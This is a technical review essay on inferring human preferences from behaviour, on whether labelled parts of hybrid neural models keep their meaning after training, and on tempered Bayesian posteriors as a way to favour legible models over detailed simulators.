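Hong and colleagues tested how the accuracy of an assumed model of human behaviour affects the estimate of a person's reward. They used small grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. In one test they recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. The estimate of the reward steadily improved as they moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this imitation.

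The unknown reward in Lunar Lander was a single number, the position of the pad, which ruled out degenerate explanations in which the players wanted nothing or wanted to crash. The first condition excludes such ambiguity in general, and Hong and colleagues say they set the issue aside because it is separate from the one they study. Their result shows that a better error model helps once the range of possible rewards is narrow enough, but it doesn't provide a way to get such a model.

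### Telling a bias from a different world

Research in 2025 and 2026 has looked at how much behaviour can reveal about planning errors. In the standard noisy model, each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that for any policy that gives every action at least a small probability, there is a reward that makes this model fit. For example, if Anna's only choice is whether to take her umbrella, and she takes it on 80% of mornings, rewards of ln 0.8 for taking it and ln 0.2 for leaving it reproduce her behaviour exactly. These need not be her actual rewards if the noisy model is wrong about her.

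Restricting the possible rewards can make errors visible. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates a driver with limited attention and treats as known the driver's wish to reach a goal and avoid cones and parked cars. It then adds an adjustable extra reward, random errors and discounting of the future to a model with unlimited attention. In one simple scenario, even the best combination failed to capture the driver's behaviour, so something other than the reward had to explain it.

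Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that passive observation sometimes cannot distinguish a biased person from an unbiased one. They consider a person who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and who learns from the results. If this person mistakes half of all failures for successes, an option that works 40% of the time seems to work 70% of the time. The person behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose option really does work 70% of the time, so an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess between the two.

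The observer can learn more by interfering with outcomes. People with confirmation bias discount an option's failures more heavily the more confident they already are in it. Biechy and colleagues propose making the same option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person learns to avoid it, while a sufficiently confident person with confirmation bias keeps choosing it. The test can miss a bias that doesn't depend on beliefs. For example, a person who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure would respond to a run of forced failures like an unbiased person.

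Even a successful test only decides between two models that the researchers wrote in advance. It shows which model describes the person correctly, if either does, and it relies on the researchers' judgement that ignoring failures is a mistake.

Other work addresses assumptions about what people believe and how people change. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model what human evaluators believe an AI system did, to interpret their feedback on it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the person's policy stays fixed. Recovering beliefs has limits, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the case where behaviour only partly determines an agent's model of the world.

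### Values that explain other values

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more optimistic. People have many preferences that they never get a chance to show. For example, he is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron whom he has never met would not want a scorpion in the bedroom. He can infer this because people value many things because they serve other things they value, such as health.

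He proposes that the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference the person believes it makes to other things they value. Suppose Miriam counts having flu as −100 and believes that vaccination lowers her risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth 6 to her, even if the injection has no intrinsic value. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might assign a reward to vaccination itself, which would give no basis for inferring that she also wants to avoid flu by other means.

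This structure could make the intended reward much shorter to describe, since a few basic values and a set of beliefs would generate the rest. It would also count against a reward that gives 1 to whatever Anna does. But it can't exclude the reversed explanation, because if we reverse the sign of every basic value, the formula reverses every derived value too, and a planner that always picks the worst option produces the same behaviour. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone smokes because they think it is harmless.

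### Choosing a level of description

In earlier posts, Steiner questions whether a predictive model of a person must contain preferences at all. The most detailed description of Anna would track her atoms, and her wish to stay dry would not appear in it. We find preferences in her only when we take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, explaining a system's behaviour by its beliefs and desires. *The AI is the model*, one of these posts, adds that the concept of a preference requires other concepts. If Steiner wants to go to the gym, a model of that wish needs a concept of him and a concept of "gym" that matches his own.

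A designer could impose the intentional stance by fixing the form of the planner. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes a 2018 method by Orseau and colleagues that puts a Solomonoff prior on utility functions and assumes that the system usually takes the best action but sometimes acts at random. The method needs this assumption about errors because behaviour alone can't separate preferences from mistakes.

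In *Training human models is an unsolved problem*, Steiner explains why it is hard to choose a good form for a model of people. If the model assumes that people are perfectly rational, it has to treat lottery tickets and driving without a seatbelt as things they value for their own sake. Allowing for laziness and bias makes the model more realistic, but then behaviour is weaker evidence of what people value. Steiner once thought that the right model of a person, trained only to predict, would learn human values automatically. He came to suspect that no such model exists, because any model flexible enough to learn human values is also flexible enough to predict people in some other way.

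*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* gives his reason for expecting training to find the other way. With ample resources, training for predictive power pushes a model towards a lower level of description than the one people use. This is the override argument applied to wants, so it too depends on a more accurate rival and on enough data and computing power. The degenerate planners don't depend on either, so the preferences label can fail long before simulating Anna's atoms becomes practical.

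Steiner concludes that there is no single true utility function for a learning system to find. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a later series of posts, he proposes comparing different models of a person's values and taking account of how people want to be modelled. One commenter thought he had shown only that a good model of someone's goals is hard to find, not that none exists. Even if one does exist, training only on prediction would not reliably select it, so the distinction matters little to a designer who uses only that kind of training.

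*The AI is the model* also doubts that values and planning can be cleanly separated. A utility function covering every possible history of the world would be too large to construct, so the planner would have to keep querying the more abstract model of the person. If a designer trained the whole system together, its parts would also adapt to each other.

Steiner suggests explicitly training a system to model people the way people do, and penalizing it for departing from that. He doubts that standard penalties on a model's complexity would be enough. He was more optimistic in his 2021 comment, where he expected much of the solution to come from a different trade-off between complexity and error. A penalty that captured how people understand one another would be complicated, and the designer might have to learn it from data. Steiner asks how the designer would then make sure that the learned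 penalty measured what it was supposed to.

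## What happens to labelled parts in trained hybrid models

Steiner's argument is about inference with nearly unlimited computing power. Researchers have built many smaller models that join designed parts to neural networks, and have measured how training affects those parts. Unlike a Solomonoff inductor, which searches through all programs, each of these models has a fixed size, and training adjusts its parameters in small steps. But training still rewards accuracy, and the network can compensate for inaccuracy in the designed part.

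After training, a labelled part may be accurate, repurposed or ignored. It is accurate if it still represents what the designer meant. It is repurposed if the model relies on it for something else, as when a part labelled "chance of rain" encodes something a person habitually does on Tuesdays. It is ignored if the rest of the model makes the predictions without it. Researchers can't distinguish these outcomes from prediction error alone. They have to compare the part's value with a known true value, or change it by hand and see whether the predictions respond as they should.

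### Replacing a model of choice one part at a time

In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) studied a game with 150 trials. On each trial, a participant chose one of four pictures and won between 1 and 100 points. Each picture's average payout drifted over time. The data cover 862 people and 617,871 choices.

The best hand-designed model, Best RL, keeps a running estimate of what each picture pays, called its Q-value. After each reward, the estimate for the chosen picture moves part of the way towards the reward:

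new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q).

If α is 0.5 and the old estimate is 50, a reward of 70 raises it to 60. Estimates for the other pictures decay towards a starting value, and a separate module handles the tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. Eckstein and colleagues then replaced these equations with neural networks and gave the networks more information at each step.

| Model | Flexible part | Choices predicted |
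|---|---|---|
| Best RL | None | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | Networks replace the equations but receive the same inputs | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | The networks also receive their previous outputs for all four pictures | 65.4% |
| Memory-ANN | Each network has its own memory of past trials | 68.3% |
| Vanilla RNN | One network with memory receives all the inputs together | 68.3% |

The percentages are for people whose data was not used in training, and guessing would score 25%. Eckstein and colleagues derived them from the models' log loss. If each percentage is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the choices people made, Best RL has an excess loss rate of about 0.17 bit per choice compared with the Vanilla RNN. That comes to about 107,000 bits over all the choices in the dataset, so by the crossover formula, a rival with this advantage could be up to that much longer and still have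 the better total score.

In RL-ANN, the label "Q-value" stayed accurate. The network could have learned any rule for combining the old value with the reward, but it learned a nearly linear one, much like the designer's equation. The Vanilla RNN predicted much better, so RL-ANN was clearly misspecified, but its networks lacked the inputs they needed to predict as well.

A part that is accurate in this sense may still describe people poorly. Participants repeated a choice more often when its last two rewards had risen than when they had fallen. RL-ANN did the opposite, because a higher earlier reward raises a running average. Its Q-value was still the running average the designer intended, but people were not choosing by running averages alone.

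In Memory-ANN, the Q-value has a new role. The network that computes it no longer receives the old value, so it can't make the incremental update that originally defined a Q-value. Instead, it maps the latest reward to a value along an S-shaped curve whose shape depends on the network's memory. The same reward can therefore produce very different Q-values, depending on rewards from up to several dozen trials earlier.

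Memory-ANN is still fairly easy to understand. The largest component of its reward memory acts as a sensitivity setting that controls how strongly differences in reward affect the Q-value. This setting also predicted how quickly people responded, although the training data did not include response times. The model keeps rewards and past actions in separate modules and adds their outputs. Removing any of its constraints did not improve its predictions. Its large gain in accuracy did not require an opaque simulator, contrary to Steiner's argument that accuracy leads to illegibility.

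The Vanilla RNN doesn't predict perfectly, however, so a larger model or dataset might reveal patterns that Memory-ANN can't express. In an earlier study, *Predictive and Interpretable* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2023), the most flexible models overfitted small training sets but were still improving at the largest, which had 825 people.

The 2023 study also shows how a labelled part can come to represent something besides what its label names. Its network learned to keep the values of low-valued pictures low, whatever reward they gave. Eckstein and colleagues warned that this might come from participants who won little and ignored their winnings because they were not paying attention. If so, a low "value" partly reflected a participant's inattention.

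One way to avoid these problems is to keep the network out of the designed model and use it only as a benchmark. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Kuperwajs and colleagues that trained networks on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of a four-in-a-row game. Comparison with the networks' accuracy exposed systematic failures in a hand-designed model of planning, which the researchers could then try to correct. Another approach is to replace the network with a formula after training. In *Learning Efficiently in Uncertain and Structured Worlds*, D'Ambrogio (2026) held fixed the parts of a decision model that psychologists already understood and let a network learn the value of gathering more information. An automated search for equations then replaced the network with exponential formulas, which also predicted behaviour in separate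 tasks.

### Physics with a neural network attached

Simulated physical systems allow a more direct test, because the researcher knows the true value of each labelled quantity. In *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling*, Takeishi and Kalousis (2021) simulated pendulums with friction and an external force. The designed part of their model was the equation for a pendulum without these forces, and its one labelled number was the natural frequency. Neural networks could add the missing forces and adjust the result. The model had to infer the frequency from a recorded motion and then reconstruct the motion.

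A second experiment simulated a quantity that spreads along a line while a current carries it. The designed part modelled only the spreading, and its labelled number was the diffusion rate. The table gives the average errors.

| Model | Pendulum reconstruction | Pendulum frequency | Diffusion reconstruction | Diffusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics only | 1.55 | 0.232 | 0.393 | 0.0103 |
| Network only | 0.438 | – | 0.0396 | – |
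| Both, without penalties | 0.370 | 1.04 | 0.0404 | 0.258 |
| Both, with penalties | 0.363 | 0.229 | 0.0437 | 0.0095 |

The incomplete physics model reconstructed the pendulum's motion badly but estimated its frequency fairly well. Adding networks greatly improved the reconstruction but made the average frequency error more than four times as large, at 1.04. The true frequency in one test recording was about 2.15, so an error that large makes the label close to useless. Takeishi and Kalousis warn that the physics part of such a model may go unused, but the frequency error doesn't show whether the part was unused or repurposed.

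With three penalties added, the frequency was accurate again and reconstruction was no worse. The first penalty keeps the full model's output close to what the physics alone would produce. The other two help the model infer the physical quantity correctly. One trains it to convert a real recording into the motion that the physics alone would have produced, and the other trains it to recover known frequencies from motions generated with the designed equation. The first penalty mattered most for the pendulum, where removing it raised the frequency error to 0.889. In the diffusion experiment, removing any one of the three more than quadrupled the error in the diffusion rate.

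In the pendulum experiment, protecting the label did not reduce accuracy, because many combinations of physics and network fit about equally well. Suppose the true relation is y = 2x + x², the designed part is ax, and a network adds whatever is missing. Every value of a then allows a perfect fit, because the network can supply (2 − a)x + x². Training on error alone therefore does not favour a = 2. The designed part can fail to match its label without any gain in accuracy, just as different combinations of planner and reward can fit the same behaviour equally well.

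*PE-MHL* (2026) reports the same problem in a system that combines a physics model with a network. It finds that the two act as inverses of each other when training minimises only prediction error. For example, if one were 5 too high and the other 5 too low, the total would still be right. The remedy is a penalty that keeps the physics parameters close to estimates made before the network was added.

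An older remedy makes the network's contribution as small as possible. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026) uses one such method, APHYNITY (Yin and colleagues, 2021), as a baseline. In the example above, minimising the average square of the network's contribution gives a single value of a. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a is 2, the correct value. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a is 2.75, because x² rises with x over that range and the designed part takes over some of the effect of x².

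A penalty on the flexible part can therefore push errors into the labelled part. In the umbrella model, if separate corrections were penalised, storing Anna's Tuesday habit as a higher "chance of rain" would incur a smaller penalty than storing it as a correction.

Simulated data can also teach a network what a label means. *A Physics-Flavored Transformer Network for Parametrizing Contraction Dynamics* (2026) uses a physical model of muscle to generate contraction curves with known constants. Training then penalises errors in both the constants and the curves they imply. In psychology, *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* trains a network on simulated learners whose parameters are known, then freezes it before applying it to people, so fitting human choices can't change what its outputs mean. But the network has learned the designer's definition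 from simulated learners that follow the designer's equations, and real people may not follow those equations.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two stages. The first stage takes an image and estimates concepts that people have labelled, such as whether a bird has black wings. The second stage predicts the species from those estimates. A user can correct an estimate by hand, which researchers call an intervention, and see how the prediction changes. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced this form of the model in 2020. By 2021, other researchers had found that the estimates also carried information beyond the labelled concepts, which they called leakage.

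*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. One of its concepts is the tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept records this. The model could output 0.91 for a high-grade tumour that has not spread and 0.97 for one that has. Both count as correct estimates of "high grade", but the second stage, which chooses the treatment from the concepts, can use the difference. A doctor who corrected the grade to exactly 1 would unknowingly change the information about spread as well.

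Concept accuracy does not reveal this. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple three-dimensional shapes, and both scored 100% on the concepts and on the final task. They then replaced the estimated concepts with the true ones. One model still did as well as a second stage trained on the true concepts, while the other scored 67 percentage points lower. Their training differed only in that the second model gave concept errors a tenth of the weight. Similar pairs on two other datasets had gaps of 30 and 14 points.

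To measure leakage, Parisini and colleagues compare how much the estimated concept ĉ and the true concept c reveal about the task's answer y:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

I(ĉ; y) is the number of bits that ĉ provides about y, and H(y) is the number needed to remove all uncertainty about y. A score of zero means the estimate provides no more information about the answer than the true concept does. In all eight dataset versions tested, higher scores went with greater harm from inserting true concepts, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) developed another measure based on information theory and tested it mainly on synthetic data.

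Leakage increased when the designed structure could not express the task. Removing relevant concepts increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a second stage too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. This supports the earlier conclusion that misspecification can lead training to override labels. But some leakage remained even when the concepts were complete and strongly supervised. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain that the usual training objective requires each part to predict its concept but doesn't require it to leave anything else out, so a part could encode the entire image and still meet the requirement.

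Almudévar and colleagues penalize any information a part carries beyond its concept. For a yes-or-no concept, training pulls the part towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. The model also adds random noise, which makes it hard to encode extra information in small differences. They report that the method makes interventions more reliable. A stricter method trains the two stages separately and passes only zeros and ones between them. This eliminates leakage but can greatly reduce accuracy when concepts are missing.

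Low leakage doesn't guarantee that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives leakage scores of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.0017 for a design called ECBM. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts can describe the image accurately without explaining how the model reached its answer.

### A dispute about harmless leakage

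*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real sets of concepts are almost always incomplete and that a useful model has to get the missing information from somewhere else. In the main experiment, the model identified bird species using 22 labelled concepts and 500 unlabelled units. Training included a penalty for wrong answers the model gave when the true concepts were inserted.

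This hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a leak-free model, and its concept estimates were almost as accurate as the leak-free model's. To check whether the two models used the concepts the same way, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid shared 4.31 of the five with the leak-free model, compared with 4.45 for two leak-free models trained from different random starting points. Without the penalty, the hybrid's overlap fell to 2.01.

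Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that training tends towards simple solutions, and that using a concept where it is already encoded takes less work than encoding it again elsewhere. Another test applied the penalty to an ordinary network, treating 22 of its units as concepts without directly training them to predict those concepts. The units came to track the concepts anyway. Given one bird with a concept and one without, the matching unit ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

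Parisini and colleagues are less willing to trust models that do well under interventions. They studied concept embedding models, which represent each concept by two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". An intervention selects the list that matches the truth. A model trained with interventions can learn to put more information about the answer in the correct list. They found this on two of five datasets. Correcting a concept then improves the prediction partly by revealing an answer the model had already stored. Earlier work had found that removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left these models' accuracy essentially unchanged.

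This objection applies less directly to Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid, which represents each concept by a single number that the intervention overwrites. Its labelled concepts seem to be accurate and in use, but its 500 other units, which are unlabelled, supply much of the remaining accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts give only a partial explanation and argues that a leak-free model with the same concepts explains no more and predicts much worse.

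### Penalties that grow with the data

The penalty for length in a Solomonoff prior is fixed, but the penalties in these experiments grow with the data. Takeishi and Kalousis add theirs to the average loss per observation, as does Espinosa Zarlenga, so the total penalty grows as fast as the total error. Suppose repurposing a part reduces the error by 0.01 bit per observation but adds a penalty of 0.02 bit per observation. After n observations, the repurposed version is 0.01n bits worse, so more data widens the gap. Steiner's claim that data will override the labels therefore doesn't apply to a designer who uses such a penalty.

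Steiner's comparison also covered only parts that one cannot train separately. Concept labels and simulated pendulums make separate training possible. A designer could ask Anna every morning how likely she thinks rain is, and train the "chance of rain" on her answers. Her preferences are harder to train this way, because records of her choices don't contain the true values of those preferences.

A penalty that data can't outweigh will also preserve a part that is wrong. *Modeling Batch Crystallization under Uncertainty Using Physics-informed Machine Learning* (2026) trains networks to predict how crystals form and penalizes them for departing from a physical model that contains an incorrect solubility formula. A moderate penalty can still help by making the predictions less variable, but a very strong one increased the error. This harm became visible with more than 40 training runs, when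 the data could have corrected the formula.

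## Charging error over a fixed horizon

In those hybrid models, someone has to design each penalty to protect a particular part. Steiner's more general remedy penalizes the length of the whole hypothesis and keeps the penalty for error from growing with the amount of data. In a postscript, Steiner describes it as minimum message length with a time constant that turns a rate of error into a total discounted error.

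### Minimum message length

Chris Wallace and David Boulton introduced minimum message length in 1968. *Minimum message length estimation of mixtures of multivariate Gaussian and von Mises-Fisher* (2015) describes their criterion as the first practical model selection criterion based on information theory. Makalic and Schmidt explain in *Introduction to minimum message length inference* (2022) that the method selects the model that gives the data the shortest two-part code. They call the statement of the model and its parameters the "assertion" and the encoded data the "detail".

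The method includes a rule for how precisely to state each parameter. Extra digits lengthen the assertion but may shorten the detail. *Asymptotic theory and first-order bias of the Wallace–Freeman estimator* (2026) notes that splitting a message in two does not by itself specify a finite code. The "strict" version fixes a list of permitted estimates in advance, chosen to make the expected message as short as possible. Makalic and Schmidt give the example of counting successes in ten trials when every success probability is equally likely beforehand. The best list has four estimates: 0 for no successes, 0.25 for one to four, 0.70 for five to nine, and 1 for ten. The expected message takes about 3.65 bits, compared with 5.01 if 0.5 is the only permitted estimate. For 30 trials the best list has six estimates, because more data justify more precision.

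Finding the best list is impractical for most models, so people usually use an approximation that Wallace and Freeman published in 1987. It assigns fewer bits to the parameters when they can move a long way without much effect on the fit.

Grünwald compares minimum message length with minimum description length, a related approach that appeared ten years later. Minimum message length always selects one model with one setting of its parameters, and its codes are as short as possible on average under a subjective prior. Grünwald observes that a strict Bayesian would report the whole posterior instead. A posterior over evolutionary trees, for example, may include several very different trees.

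### From an error rate to a fixed charge

Let L(M) be the length of model M in bits, e(M) its average log loss per observation, and n the number of observations. The usual two-part code selects the model that minimises

L(M) + n·e(M).

The length stays the same as data accumulate, while the charge for error grows without limit. Steiner gives no formula for the alternative, but the description fits

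L(M) + T·e(M),

where T, the fixed error horizon, is a constant number of observations.

T comes from a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Suppose the model's error on the next observation counts in full, its error on the one after that counts γ times as much, the next γ² times as much, and so on. With an error of e each time, the total is

S = e + γe + γ²e + …

Everything after the first term is γ times the whole sum, so S = e + γS, and therefore S = e/(1 − γ). This is T·e with

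T = 1/(1 − γ).

A discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 observations, and 0.999999 gives a million.

In this version, e(M) is an average over all the data, so the estimate of each model's error keeps improving while the charge for that error stays bounded. A designer could instead discount old observations, which would be useful if Anna's habits change. The choice of model would then depend mostly on the last few multiples of T observations, and it could keep fluctuating no matter how much data accumulated.

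The table uses the figures from the crossover example, in which the legible model is 10^4 bits long, the simulator is 10^9 bits long, and the legible model loses 0.01 bit more per observation than the simulator. The table leaves out any loss from the simulator's own error because both models incur it.

| Horizon | Score of the legible model | Score of the simulator | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 10^6 | 10^4 + 10^4 = 20,000 bits | 10^9 bits | Legible model |
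| T = 10^12 | 10^4 + 10^10, or about 10^10 bits | 10^9 bits | Simulator |

The scores are equal when T is about 10^11, the same as the crossover point under the usual rule. A fixed horizon therefore gives the same ranking as the usual rule would after T observations. With T = 10^6, the simulator scores worse even if the designer has 10^20 observations.

The rule also limits the length of any model it can select. A model that gives even odds on the umbrella every morning takes almost no bits to state and loses exactly one bit each morning, or T bits in total. Another model can therefore reduce the error by at most T bits. At T = 10^6, the rule can't select a model more than a million bits longer than the even-odds model, whatever the data.

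The Tuesday correction is much harder to keep out. It takes 30 bits and saves one bit a week, so it improves the score whenever T is above 210 mornings. But the legible model takes 10^4 bits, so it can't beat even odds unless T is above 10^4, and at that horizon the correction saves more than 1,400 bits. No value of T therefore keeps this legible model and excludes the correction. To do both, the designer would also have to change the universal machine so that the legible model took far fewer bits or the correction took far more.

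### Raising the likelihood to a power

The fixed horizon has an exact counterpart in Bayesian statistics. A model with an average log loss of e(M) gives the data a probability, or likelihood, of 2^(−n·e(M)). Raise this to the power T/n and multiply by the prior weight 2^(−L(M)), and the result is

2^(−L(M)) × 2^(−T·e(M)) = 2^(−(L(M) + T·e(M))).

The model with the best fixed-horizon score therefore has the most weight in a tempered posterior, a Bayesian posterior that raises the likelihood to a power below one. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews such methods and treats the ordinary posterior as a compromise between minimizing expected log loss on the data and staying close to the prior. The power changes the relative weight of these two aims, which is what Steiner asked for.

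Most research on tempering holds the power constant as data accumulate, which would only delay the crossover to the simulator. A power of one half moves it from 10^11 observations to 2 × 10^11. *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2023) proves a related result for models with a fixed, small number of parameters. Constant tempering widens the posterior, but with enough data the posterior's mean behaves like the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter setting that fits the data best. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) likewise finds that tempering has no meaningful effect on predictions in moderate to large samples. To prevent the crossover permanently, the power has to shrink in proportion to 1/n.

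The power T/n has a flaw at the start, because it is greater than one until n reaches T. With T = 10^6 and 1,000 mornings of data, each morning would count a thousand times, and the model would badly overfit. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, use a power that avoids this:

α/(α + n).

Their α corresponds to T, and n observations then count as nα/(α + n). If α is 10^6, then 1,000 mornings count as 999, a million count as 500,000, and no amount of data counts as more than a million.

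### The coarsened posterior

Miller and Dunson start from the assumption that the model describes idealised data and that the recorded data are a slightly corrupted version, rather than from a discount factor. Instead of the probability that the model would produce exactly the recorded data, which ordinary updating uses, they use the probability that it would produce data within a distance R of the recorded data. R is unknown, so they give it an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. They measure distance by relative entropy, which is an average excess log loss in natural logarithms. The result, which they call a coarsened posterior, is approximately a tempered posterior with power α/(α + n).

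Miller and Dunson's first example amounts to testing whether a coin is fair. The alternative is that it has some unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. The two hypotheses start with equal probability. They allow for corruption that shifts the share of heads by about 0.02. Near one half, a shift of ε corresponds to a relative entropy of about 2ε², so Miller and Dunson set α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250.

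They then simulate data with 51% heads, as if corruption had disturbed a fair coin. The ordinary posterior favours fairness at first, but if exactly 51% of tosses are heads, it reaches even odds after about 24,000 tosses and gives fairness about one chance in two million after 100,000. The coarsened probability of fairness remains high, levelling off at about 96%. It still falls when the discrepancy is well beyond the tolerance, reaching about 0.3% with 56% heads.

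In this example the remedy does what the designer wanted. The data are not exactly what a fair coin would produce, but a person would still find "the coin is fair" the most useful description, and more data do not overturn it.

### Models that keep growing

Another of Miller and Dunson's examples involves choosing between models of different sizes. A mixture model treats data as coming from several groups, each with its own distribution. Miller and Dunson generated data from two equal-sized groups with skew-normal (lopsided) distributions, then fitted a model with up to ten groups, each of which had to follow a symmetrical bell curve. They set α to 100 and generated five datasets at each of five sizes, from 20 to 10,000 observations.

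The ordinary posterior favoured more and more groups as the datasets grew, because several bell curves added together can approximate one lopsided curve. At 10,000 observations, a typical fitted model had many small groups that obscured the two real ones. The coarsened posterior strongly supported two groups however much data there was. It fitted the data less closely, but its groups still corresponded to the real ones. Miller and Dunson chose α = 100 because someone looking at 100 points can see two groups but can't tell that the groups don't follow bell curves.

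The ordinary posterior's behaviour is an instance of Steiner's argument, though nothing in it resembles a simulator. The parts keep their form and increase in number, but "group" no longer means what the designer intended. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) prove that this is a general problem in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*. If the assumed shape is even slightly wrong, but enough groups of that shape can approximate the data as closely as one likes, then under mild conditions the posterior probability of any particular number of groups goes to zero as data accumulate. On gene-expression data from mouse brains and human lungs, the posterior looked concentrated at each sample size, but the number of groups it concentrated on rose as the researchers added data. Capping the number of groups doesn't solve the problem, because the posterior then typically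 concentrates on the cap.

A better model can sometimes stop the growth without a horizon. *On Misspecified Error Distributions in Bayesian Functional Clustering* (2025) studies methods that sort whole curves into groups. If the model treats related errors at neighbouring points on a curve as independent, it tends to create extra groups as more points are measured per curve. A model that allows for related errors need not do this. Anna would similarly add the colleague to the model.

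### SafeBayes

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), Grünwald and van Ommen study a different way in which posteriors drift towards complicated models. In the simplest version of their experiment, a fair coin determines how each data point is generated. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is random noise around zero. On tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The candidate models are polynomials of increasing degree that all assume the noise is equally strong everywhere. The best prediction is always y = 0, which the simplest model can make. But as the amount of data grows, the ordinary posterior moves to polynomials of higher and higher degree, which predict y badly.

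Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, learns the power from the data. For each power in a list, it goes through the observations in order. At each one, it forms the tempered posterior from the earlier observations and computes the expected log loss of a single hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior. It then selects the power with the lowest total expected loss. With 100 data points and polynomials of degree up to 50, it chose a power of about 0.4 and predicted well.

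The random draw is essential because it penalises a posterior whose hypotheses disagree. Suppose the posterior is evenly split between two hypotheses, one giving an event a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. If the event happens, the mixture, which gives it a probability of one half, loses one bit. A randomly drawn hypothesis loses either 0.15 or 3.32 bits, which averages 1.74. When Grünwald and van Ommen scored the mixture instead, the method tended to choose a power close to one and did not improve the predictions.

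SafeBayes would not do what Steiner wants. In the polynomial experiment, the best available hypothesis was also the simplest, but the simulator of Anna really does predict better than its simpler rivals. Experiments in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) suggest that the power SafeBayes selects approaches a constant as data accumulate. A constant power of 0.4 would only move the simulator's crossover from 10^11 to 2.5 × 10^11 observations. Grünwald and van Ommen also say that ordinary Bayesian inference is fine for anyone interested in log loss itself, which is the measure by which the simulator predicts better.

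### Choosing the horizon

Statisticians have proposed many ways to set the power, and *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that these methods reflect different goals. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, derives a formula intended to make the posterior's statements of uncertainty more reliable. Others propose simulating data from the fitted model and choosing the power that makes the simulations most resemble the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that this can fail completely in a standard linear model. If the noise level is known, the check gives the same result for every power. If it is unknown and has a standard uninformative prior, the data don't affect the result, so they can't inform the choice of power.

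Cross-validation leaves out one observation at a time and selects the power that best predicts the omitted observations. In 2026, Ray and colleagues tried a Bayesian version on simulated data, with a model that omitted an important variable. The selected power fell roughly as n^(−1.04) as the sample size grew from 100 to 5,000, which is close to a fixed horizon. This is likely because the omitted variable made the data noisier than the model assumed, and a vague posterior compensated by widening the predictions. But when they repeated the test on survey data on the wages of 28,155 men, the selected power was so large that it was effectively infinite, so cross-validation does not reliably produce a fixed horizon.

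A more basic problem is that choosing T for predictive accuracy would not keep out the simulator. Given enough data to show that the simulator predicts better, the chosen horizon would be long enough to admit it, so the designer has to set T for some reason other than accuracy.

Miller and Dunson choose α based on how much corruption they expect, which gives an awkward answer for Anna. If the designer expects the legible model's simplifications to add 0.01 bit of error per morning, or 0.0069 in natural logarithms, α is 1/0.0069, or about 144. That horizon is short enough to exclude the 30-bit Tuesday correction, and far too short for a 10^4-bit model to beat even odds.

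Miller and Dunson also suggest trying several values of α and comparing the results. They predicted the birth weights of 2,379 babies from 71 characteristics of the babies and their mothers. With α = 100, the model typically used only the baby's length. With α = 500, it added the mother's weight at delivery and, less often, the length of the pregnancy. The ordinary posterior used about ten characteristics. Varying α produces a series of descriptions at different levels of detail but doesn't identify one level as correct. The series resembles Kolmogorov's structure function, which gives the best fit available at each level of complexity.

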